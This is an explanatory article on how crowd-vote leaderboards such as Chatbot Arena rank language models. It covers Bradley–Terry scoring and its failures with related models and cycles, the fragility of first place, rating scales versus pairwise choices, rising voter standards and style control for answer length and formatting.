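| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52 |
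| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 53 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 54 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 1488 ±4 | 45,111 | 56 |

The leader is probably better than the tenth model, because the 26-point gap is much larger than its margin of error of about 11. But allowing for that margin, the leader would win only 52 to 55 of every 100 battles. The gap is wider in web development, where the first model led the tenth by 77 points, enough to win about 61 battles in 100.

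A model's score becomes more settled as votes accumulate, but the number of votes doesn't measure the model's popularity, because Arena decides which models appear. The count can also fall, as it did for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,273 votes two weeks earlier and 4,255 in this table, probably because Arena had filtered some out. Its score still rose by a point. Arena recalculates scores from the whole set of votes at each update, so a model's score can change because of battles between other models.

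Ranks can change much more than scores. In the table for 31 August to 6 September, reported by IT之家, the first-place model scored 1507 ±5 and the tenth-place model 1492 ±5, so the leader's expected win rate against the tenth model was about 52%. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505 points, and by late November it had fallen to seventh although it had lost only 2 points.

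## Where one score per model breaks down

Because Arena gives every model a single score, it assumes that model A's odds of beating model C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. Ameli and colleagues analysed votes up to September 2024, in which only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models had been compared directly.

The rule is an assumption about how people vote, and their actual votes can contradict it. Voters may compare two similar models differently from two unrelated ones. They may also want such different things that no single ranking of the models reflects all their preferences.

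### Votes between close relatives

The multiplication rule follows from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the axiom, someone's odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. A year later the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which others retold with buses. If a traveller is equally happy to go by car or by red bus, and a blue bus starts running on the same route, the axiom gives each option a third of the trips. In practice the car would probably keep about half, because the blue bus would take its passengers from the red one.

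Similar options also cause trouble when there are only two to choose from. If the blue bus leaves five minutes earlier than the other, a traveller choosing between them might take it nearly every time, because they differ so little otherwise. Five minutes would hardly matter in a choice between bus and car. So the better of two near-copies should beat the other more often than its overall appeal suggests.

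Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They then fitted the usual scores together with a multiplier for each kind of relationship, which scales the gap between the two models' scores. The last column below shows what each multiplier does to a 100-point lead.

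| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Wins in 100 from a 100-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 69 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 67 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 66 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (reference) | – | 64 |

Votes between two models are more one-sided when the models are more closely related. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 105 points, compared with about 73 from the indirect results.

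Timing could have produced a false effect, because Arena gives new models extra battles, often against their predecessors. But the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week. Unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so similar launch dates don't explain the result either. Newer votes, from 2025, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though these are less certain because that dataset is a thirteenth of the size.

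Voters called 44% of battles between versions of the same model a tie, compared with 35% of those between unrelated models, so they either couldn't tell two near-copies apart or told them apart quite clearly. Arena's ordinary table counts ties as half wins, which lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the failure is milder there than in the headline figures.

### Why near-copies are easier to separate

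A vote depends partly on what the voter wanted. Suppose a tenant wants a short letter to the landlord, and both Llama models write long ones. That preference counts against both letters equally, so the vote depends on their quality. If one of the letters came from an unrelated model that writes briefly, the tenant might choose it for its brevity even if the Llama letter were otherwise better.

An older statistical model, by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, represents this by giving each answer a score plus a random amount. Two related AI models share part of that random amount, and the shared part cancels when a voter compares them. If the random amounts for unrelated models are independent, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the random amounts for two versions of the same model.

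The answers themselves fit this explanation. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted one-sided results so well that knowing the models' family added almost nothing, though it still helped in the 2024 votes. In both sets, similar wording and layout mattered more than similar meaning. The data can't show whether individual voters focus on the remaining differences or groups of voters like or dislike a whole family of models.

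Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the multiplication rule but not the full axiom. To test the axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge sets of two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the other two models, it took votes mostly from that model, as in the blue bus example. The odds of the dissimilar model beating the original were about 10% higher than when the third answer came from an unrelated model of similar strength. Most of this shift disappeared when they compared choices within the same prompt, so some of it probably arises because similar models do well and badly on the same prompts. The evidence from people is even weaker. Among 1,396 people who had rated several answers on one screen, the shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

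### What a correction changes

Adding the multipliers to the scoring, along with similar terms for ties, barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two siblings swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, where the multiplication rule works well, so these votes largely determine the scores.

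The correction matters more for predicting individual battles. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had held out, the odds predicted from the plain scores were about 9% too close to even for related models, and the correction roughly halved that error. When they applied the same multipliers to newer models without refitting them, the improvement in predicting winners was too small to confirm.

At the top of the table, the effect is negligible. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 2 points, and multiplying that lead by even 1.37 would give less than 3. When the gap is large, a company could noticeably underestimate how often people would prefer its new version to the old one. It can avoid this by having people compare the two directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other models left an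 error of 2.5 percentage points no matter how many were collected.

### When voters want different things

Averaging votes from different groups can produce a ranking that suits none of them. Suppose half the voters are programmers and half write letters, and they compare three models called Coder, Writer and Generalist.

| Battle | Programmers | Letter writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist beats Coder | 40% | 80% | 60% |
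| Generalist beats Writer | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Coder beats Writer | 86% | 14% | 50% |

Generalist ranks first, 70 points ahead of both rivals. But programmers prefer Coder and letter writers prefer Writer, so each group would do better with a lower-ranked model. The win rates in every column fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so checking the multiplication rule wouldn't reveal the problem, and collecting more votes wouldn't help either.

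The leader also depends on the mix of voters. If programmers cast more than three quarters of the votes, Coder would take first place, even though neither the models nor anyone's tastes had changed. The average is still useful to an office that must buy one model for both groups, which might sensibly choose Generalist. Gu and colleagues found that real users' preferences do differ by profession.

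With three groups, there may be no sensible order at all. Suppose the groups are equally large and always vote according to these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B in 67% of battles. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. This is called a Condorcet cycle: the voters as a group have no consistent order, even though each voter does. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

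*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's preferences vary independently, cycles become hard to avoid as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into separate groups of three. Each group has at least a fixed chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does shrinks with every added group. For example, three voters who rank three options at random produce a cycle 1 time in 18. With 90 options, or 30 such groups, the chance of at least one cycle is above 80%. Real voters agree much more than random ones, so we can't infer from the proof how common cycles are on Arena.

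### Cycles in real votes

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for cycles in seven sets of human comparisons, five of them from Arena, and four of the seven contained at least one. In Arena's votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the votes on image generation, the three win rates in one cycle were 52%, 52% and 51%.

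Margins that small are weak evidence. Telling a 51% win rate from an even match takes about 9,600 votes on that pair. Three equally good models would also show a cycle a quarter of the time by chance, and a table of many similar models contains many groups of three. Gharat and colleagues took the measured win rates at face value, and in three of the datasets they included pairs that had been compared only once.

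Bakshi and colleagues provide some evidence that cycles matter little in Arena's text votes. They fitted a more flexible model that allows cycles, and it predicted new votes almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry. If large, stable cycles were common, the more flexible model should have predicted clearly better.

This still doesn't prove that a consistent order exists. Most tests assume there are no cycles unless the data show otherwise, so any ranking can appear consistent if there are too few votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses this. Its test assumes that a cycle exists and rejects that assumption only if the three models closest to forming one clearly don't. In simulations with a real cycle at 60% win rates, the test never found the order consistent. However, it needs the same number of votes on every pair, so it can't yet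 handle Arena's very uneven data. It would also need a great many votes on the leading models, because their win rates against each other are close to 50%.

### A model that beats all the others

First place can be clear even when there is a cycle lower in the ranking. In all seven of their datasets, Gharat and colleagues found one model that beat every other model in the set more than half the time. In the image generation votes, the leader's win rates ranged from 60% to 74%, and the cycle was among the models below it. With a lead that large, it is meaningful to call the leader the best model in the set, even if the order of the rest is doubtful. However, the sets were small selections of models. One of the Arena text sets had only five, and Llama 4 Maverick won.

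A model that beats all the others can still miss first place in the ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of battles, while B beats C in 90%. With equal numbers of battles per pair, A wins 51% overall and B wins 69.5%. B gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, although voters slightly prefer A in direct comparisons. Smaller conflicts of this kind appeared in six of the seven datasets, where at least one model beat another head to head without having a higher average win rate overall. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 were one such pair. For someone choosing between two particular models, a direct comparison with enough votes is better evidence than their ranks.

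### How few votes decide first place

Even if one score per model described people's preferences perfectly, the order of two close scores could depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, deleted the votes with the largest effects, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two changed which model ranked first.

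The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and January 2024. Both deleted votes were losses by the November version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved from second place to first. Upsets have the most influence because they differ most from the results the scores predict. A model's score drops nearly twice as much when it loses a battle it had a predicted 90% chance of winning as when it loses an even one.

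In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the exercise on seven datasets and also tried reversing votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader and includes two sets of sports results for comparison.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deleted, Huang and colleagues | Deleted, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
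|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Both searches are approximate and can miss a smaller set of votes, which probably explains why their results for WebDev Arena differ so much. The basketball row shows that first place can be fragile outside crowd voting and chatbot rankings too, since any close race depends on a few results.

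MT-Bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be due to its expert judges and carefully written questions. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because a version with AI judges still needed 40 deletions out of 2,400 votes. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are most fragile where scores are close, and MT-Bench has fewer close scores because it compares only six models.

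Two votes out of 57,477 is about 0.003%, but most of those votes involved neither of the leading models, so the leader's own votes are a fairer comparison. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes and led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points. By a rough calculation, deleting about 90 of Carbon's ordinary wins would erase that lead. Those 90 wins are 0.001% of the votes behind the ranking but 2% of Carbon's own. Erasing its 39-point lead over Kimi K3, in 22nd place, would take about 450 deletions, or more than a tenth of its votes. First place was therefore close to a tie, while Carbon's lead over Kimi K3 would survive a good deal of bad data.

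These studies also deliberately chose the most damaging votes, as an attacker might, but ordinary mistakes aren't targeted that way. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 Arena votes at random, the overall order barely moved. Even 30 chosen reversals swapped the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models in that dataset.

A stricter test required two neighbouring models to change places so decisively that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. At the border between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena votes, this raised the number of deletions needed from 2 to 19. Across the datasets, the stricter test took about 13 times as many changes on average. The exact ratio is uncertain because the intervals came from a simplified formula, but readers who treat overlapping intervals as a tie are much harder to mislead than those who look only at rank.

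Removing a whole model had a wider effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Arena set, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. If there had been unlimited votes that fitted the formula exactly, the others would have kept their order. The study doesn't separate the effect of having fewer votes from the effect of a poor fit. Either way, a leaderboard that discards votes involving withdrawn models could reorder the ones that remain.

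### Other ways to turn votes into a ranking

The simplest alternative to Bradley–Terry is a model's average win rate against all the others, with every opponent counted equally. Another method, rank centrality, scores a model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they kept switching between models and were more likely to move to one that people prefer. Both methods still put the models in one order, but neither assumes that odds multiply.

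*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to early Arena votes on 20 models. The resulting rankings largely agreed with each other and with the original ranking. In simulations, a method that assumed the Bradley–Terry formula was the most accurate when the formula was true, and a more flexible method did better when it wasn't. The simulations are a reasonable argument for keeping Bradley–Terry where votes are scarce and the fit is good.

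Ameli and colleagues kept one score per model but allowed the random variation in different models' performance to be correlated, as in Thurstone's approach. They compared rankings from 12 versions of their method, some with correlations and some without. The top models' positions stayed stable, while the order lower down varied more.

This is consistent with the finding that two votes can change the leader. All 12 versions used the same votes, so any luck in those votes affected all of them. A different formula can't remove that luck, but more informative votes could reduce it. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are. Arena's regression could then give confident votes more weight.

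## Likert ratings and how they differ from choices

The psychologist Rensis Likert described the best-known kind of rating scale in 1932, as a way of measuring attitudes. Unlike an Arena vote, a Likert rating can record how good a single answer was or how much better it was than another. Only a rating of a single answer shows whether it was any good, because one letter to a landlord can be much better than another and still be unusable.

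### Strict and lenient judges

Arena chose comparisons because judges differ in strictness. When letters are graded individually, a strict judge can give the better letter a lower grade than a lenient judge gives the worse one, even if both judges agree on which letter is better and by how much.

| | Better letter | Worse letter |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge's grade | 5 | 4 |
| Strict judge's grade | 3 | 2 |
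| Average if both judges read both letters | 4 | 3 |
| Result if the strict judge reads only the better letter and the lenient judge only the worse one | 3 | 4 |

In the last row the worse letter wins 4 to 3, although neither judge thinks it is better.

Using many judges reduces this error if they are assigned to models at random. If strictness varies between judges with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 100 different people grade each model once, differences in strictness alone will typically make the gap between two models' averages wrong by about 0.14 points. Adding judges doesn't help if one model consistently gets stricter ones, as it might if people graded it two years after its rival.

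Averaging grades also assumes that all the steps on the scale are the same size. Suppose model A always gets a 3, while model B gets a 1 half the time and a 4 the other half. A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But if a 4 is worth twice as much as a 3 to the person using the answers, it should count as 6, and B is ahead, 3.5 to 3.

Grading the difference between two answers avoids most of the trouble with strictness, although people may disagree about what counts as "much better". Some evidence suggests that the strength of a preference is still informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI models use what they remember about a person, participants compared answers on a five-point scale and judged some pairs again in another session. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they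 had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers still considered the weak preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

### How the SEAL leaderboards worked

For the SEAL leaderboards of 2024, raters used a scale to rate the difference between answers and filled in a checklist for each answer. Scale AI's *Coding*, the method page for the programming leaderboard, describes the process in most detail. People with programming experience wrote about 2,500 prompts, without copying from public code or question sites. Reviewers cut these to 1,500, and auditors then cut them to 1,000. About a fifth asked for new code, and the rest for other work such as fixing, explaining or translating existing code. The leaderboard for following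 instructions had 1,054 prompts, and the Spanish one had 1,000.

Secret prompts can still leak, because a company can see in its own logs what people ask its models. So Scale AI normally accepted a model only if its developer had not encountered the prompts before. It made exceptions for major launches and greyed out those models in the table.

Scale AI compared each pair of models at least 50 times, each time on a randomly chosen prompt. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, a news report on the launch, describes batches of 50 prompts per pair. For the 11 models Scale AI tested at the time, one batch per pair comes to 2,750 comparisons.

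For each comparison in coding, an expert judge first assessed each answer separately, deciding yes or no whether it followed the prompt, was correct, ran efficiently and was easy to read. The judge ran any substantial code as part of this step. The judge then compared the answers on a seven-point scale, from 1 (the first is much better) to 7 (the second is much better), and wrote down the reasons. Three people did every task independently, two layers of reviewers checked their work, and auditors rechecked a random 10%. On Arena, a single visitor judges each battle and nobody checks the verdict.

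Scale AI converted the preferences into Bradley–Terry scores on a chess-style scale and estimated confidence intervals with the bootstrap. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses only the winner of each comparison, so "much better" and "slightly better" count as the same win unless the software gives strong preferences extra weight.

Scale AI ranked the models by the rule Arena used at the time, which let several models share a place. In the last coding table, from early 2025, the leader had 1237 points (±31), and the next eight models shared second place with scores from 1083 to 1137. The intervals ranged from ±22 to ±38, several times as wide as those of Arena's leading models today, because careful expert judgements are expensive and Scale AI had far fewer of them.

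Mathematics was scored differently because the problems had correct answers. Scale AI wrote a new set of school problems, GSM1k, modelled on the public GSM-8K, and graded each model on whether its answers were right. In one 2024 table the scores ranged from 37.51 to 96.60 out of 100. Such a score is meaningful without comparison to any other model.

The checklist gave the coding leaderboard something similar. Scale AI used it in 2024 to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in April and May of that year:

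| | April version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the last coding table | 891 | 994 |
| Overall correctness | 39% | 52% |
| Answers with errors in correctness | 35% | 25% |
| Answers with problems of readability | 30% | 24% |

The 103-point lead means that judges should prefer the May version about 64 times in 100. Almost half of the May version's answers still had something wrong with them, which the lead doesn't measure. "Overall correctness" is apparently the share of answers that passed every check, since it is much lower than the share without errors in correctness alone. The 52% is probably the most useful number in the table for someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

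Scale AI has since retired all four kinds of leaderboard, marking instruction following and mathematics as deprecated from January 2025, and coding and Spanish from March 2025. According to Scale AI's *Leaderboards*, people design the tests and define the criteria for the newer SEAL leaderboards, while language models help to apply them at scale. One of these, MultiNRC, tests reasoning in several languages. Scale AI reports that its automatic judge matches human judgement more than 95% of the time, but the questions have short, objective answers that leave a judge little to decide. Human experts still do all the judging on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, and users cast the votes on Showdown.

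### A separate grade for each quality

In HELM Instruct, a test from Stanford University, a judge sees one prompt and a single answer, and grades the answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) argue in *HELM Instruct* that a relative score can't show how good a model is. GPT-4's Arena score at the time, 1162, didn't show whether it made things up in 1% of its answers or in 50%. They are right, although none of their five criteria directly measures factual accuracy.

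They also object that a single vote mixes several qualities. When asked how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes, one model offers two short suggestions and another lists seven with explanations. A reader could reasonably prefer either. Separate grades can show that the long answer is more complete and the short one more concise, so people can decide which quality matters more to them.

Two groups of paid workers and two language models graded answers from four AI models. GPT-4 had the highest average in 10 of the 20 combinations of judge and criterion, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 led on understandability and harmlessness, often narrowly. Many models came close to full marks for understandability but did worst on helpfulness and conciseness. Developers can use these scores to decide what to improve.

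But the grades also depended on the judge. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The language models gave most answers 5 for understandability, which made the answers hard to tell apart, and were harsher than people about conciseness. Testing judges in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The workers hired through Amazon's crowdwork site had to grade within one point of the right answer on more than 85% of 17 test examples. Someone who always graded a point too high would pass, as would someone who always graded a point too low, and their grades would be as far apart as those of the lenient and strict judges of the letters.

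### How often grades and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the answer with the higher grade also wins a direct comparison, as it would if grades and choices measured the same thing. People graded single answers from Alpaca, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. People also compared the same answers in pairs and either chose one or called them equal. The table shows the results for 500 pairs.

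| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Grades and choice favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Tie in the grades, winner in the choice | 27.5% |
| Winner in the grades, tie in the choice | 17.5% |
| Grades and choice favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The formats agree in the first two rows, which add up to 40.6% of pairs, so Bansal and colleagues report that they disagree about 60% of the time. That figure overstates the conflict, because three quarters of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. The formats favor opposite responses in 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both formats produce a winner.

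Some of this would happen even if the format stayed the same, because people disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%. The comparison is rough, since a majority's choice varies less than an individual's, but it suggests that switching from choices to grades changes the verdict about as much as asking a different person.

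Ratings produced more ties than choices did, 40.8% against 30.9%. About 80% of the answers scored above 4 out of 7 and many got full marks, which made small differences hard to register. Pairs where the two methods disagreed were also closer in quality than pairs where they agreed. The annotators' explanations show no simple pattern beyond that. In one case they rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one side by side. In another they preferred the denser answer side by side but had marked it down for its density when rating it alone.

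The format can also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained two programs to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, one using an AI judge's ratings and the other using its choices. People then compared each program's picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each program added to Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the picks | Program trained on grades | Program trained on choices |
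|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By grading | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The program trained on choices was well ahead when people chose, but the two programs were about equal when people graded. With 553 test prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the lead in the bottom row is too small to show a reversal.

Newer work mostly uses AI judges. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges for synthetic speech, one judge gave a recording the same whole-number grade with and without added silence 84–86% of the time. When it had to choose between the two versions, it preferred the one with silence only about 7% of the time. It evidently detected the difference, but the scale was too coarse to record it. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, had language models grade answers both singly and side by side. Grading two answers together made the grades more accurate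 and improved identification of the preferred answer by up to 18%. Adding graded examples to the prompt helped less. It may therefore be worth showing judges two answers even if the aim is to grade each one, though tests on language models can't establish that people would benefit as much.

### Standards that rise over time

Strictness also changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for unchanged pairs of models. They explain the rise with a simple model of voting, in which a visitor has a minimum standard, rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the two answers are worth 6 and 5 to the visitor. The first answer wins if the minimum is 4, but the visitor votes "both are bad" if the minimum is 7, even though they still prefer the first answer.

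If standards rise, people should reject more pairs without changing their minds about which model is better, as happened in 2024. Rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points over the period, and replaced decisive votes rather than ties. The stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed flat, with a total change between −1.9 and +1.9 points.

Harsher votes could have other causes, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise survived when they held each of these constant:

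| Possible cause | Votes or adjustment used | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| – | All 1.26 million votes | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven labels such as complexity | 1.63 |
| Changes to the models | Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Changes to the models | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
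| Changes to the website | Only trends between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The study had already left out any model name that a company could redirect to a newer version. But a company can also change how a fixed version behaves, for example by giving it new hidden instructions. This would often change the length of its answers, so the models whose answer lengths stayed steady are a useful check.

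The rise appeared in all 28 of the study's main checks, at between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month. Only one of these estimates was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That check used prompts that many visitors had sent, and it came closest to keeping the questions the same. Judging by the lower figures in the table, changes to the models or the website could explain part of the rise, but not all of it.

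The last two rows rule out the idea that harsh voters replaced lenient ones. Newcomers' first votes were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so the change looks like slow adjustment to better AI in general. The study can't prove this, because models improved so steadily that their progress is almost impossible to separate from the passing of time. It also can't show whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its faults.

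If users' standards rise as models improve, the share of "both are bad" votes can stay flat despite a great deal of progress. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Across all battles, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

The drift can also affect a ranking based on choices. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model gets two thirds of decisive votes and 19% of all votes are ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, as they did for the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the stronger model's lead shrinks from about 77 points to about 68, even though it still gets two thirds of decisive votes.

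Unchanged models can be used to correct for the drift. Suppose rejections in one model's battles rise from 15% to 23%, while rejections in battles between other unchanged models rise by 7 points. The shared 7 points probably come from the voters, which leaves 1 point for the model itself. Chen and colleagues did this for eighteen models, always estimating the shared change from battles that didn't involve the model being corrected. Before the correction, seventeen seemed to be getting worse, and the average across all eighteen was 1.40 points worse a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19, and only three still clearly seemed to be getting worse.

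The correction isn't always appropriate. If people reject more answers because they now need AI for harder work, a company measuring customer satisfaction should use the uncorrected figure. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both figures.

### Order and adequacy

Choices can rank models, but they don't show whether any of them is good enough. Grades can show that, as long as people allow for differences in what a grade means between judges and over time. An evaluation can collect both, and Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters to pick a winner and then say separately whether each answer is acceptable. On Arena, a visitor who thinks both answers are bad but one is better can record only one of those opinions.

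The order of the questions may affect the answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranks synthetic speech in Indian languages, locks each listener's overall choice before asking about six separate qualities. Scale AI's coding judges assessed separate qualities first, and may have felt obliged to prefer the answer with more ticks. Locking the choice first prevents this, but listeners can still adjust their later judgements to fit that choice.

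The Remote Labor Index shows how much the two formats can differ. Freelancers supplied 240 completed projects, such as videos, 3D models and reports. Half of the projects took them more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, experts compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it falls short of, meets or exceeds the standard a reasonable client would accept. They also compare agents with each other, and these choices produce chess-style scores, with the human work fixed at 1,000.

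When the index launched, the choices consistently ranked newer agents above older ones, but the best agent's work was acceptable on only 2.5% of projects. By 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, almost twice the next model's rate. Someone choosing between agents could have used the chess-style scores from the start, but only the percentages show that the leader still fails on about five projects in six.

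Scale AI reports that the experts agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. Agreement would be high even by chance, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Always having the same freelancer's work in front of them is a better safeguard, because it should keep the experts' standard steadier than grading from memory would. Their idea of what a reasonable client would accept could still change.

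## Length, formatting and tone

If two models each write a letter about a broken boiler, and both letters get the tenant's rights correct and ask for a repair within a week, a voter may choose the longer letter or the one with a bold subject line. Surface features like these can decide more battles when two models are close in substance, and the leading models on Arena are very close.

Part of this reflects real preference. Headings help a reader find the right step in a long guide, and a letter may be longer because it gives the dates of earlier complaints. But a tenant who can't check the law may take length as a sign of care and choose a padded letter they would reject if they knew more.

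Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's chat tool tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after adjusting for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people associate the delay with deeper thinking, but says an unmeasured factor could also explain the link.

### How style control works

In August 2024 LMSYS added a correction called style control to the leaderboard. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) begins by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low, contrary to people's experience. The correction estimates how much four features sway votes: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The last three come from Markdown, simple typed marks that chat sites turn into formatting.

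For each battle, the software compares answers A and B on every feature:

difference = (A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The software then rescales each feature so that a value of 1 means a gap of one standard deviation.

These rescaled differences enter the Bradley–Terry fit as extra terms. With LMSYS's first estimates converted to Arena points, the formula for a single battle is:

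A's lead in this battle = A's score − B's score + 43 × length + 5 × lists + 4 × headings + 3 × bold

The software estimates the scores and the four multipliers together. It can separate the effect of length from a model's score because a model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often in battles where A's answer is much longer, the software attributes the extra wins to length.

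Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, which would normally give it a lead of 70 points. If A's answers are always one standard deviation longer and the formatting is the same, length accounts for 43 of those points, leaving an adjusted lead of 27. With that lead, A would be expected to win about 54 of 100 battles if both models wrote equally long answers.

### Length matters most

The table shows how many points a one-standard-deviation gap in each feature was worth. The last column comes from a later fit that also included tone and emoji.

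| Feature | All four features, 2024 | Formatting without length, 2024 | With tone and emoji, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | – | 41 |
| Lists | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| Headings | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Bold text | 3 | 10 | 2 |

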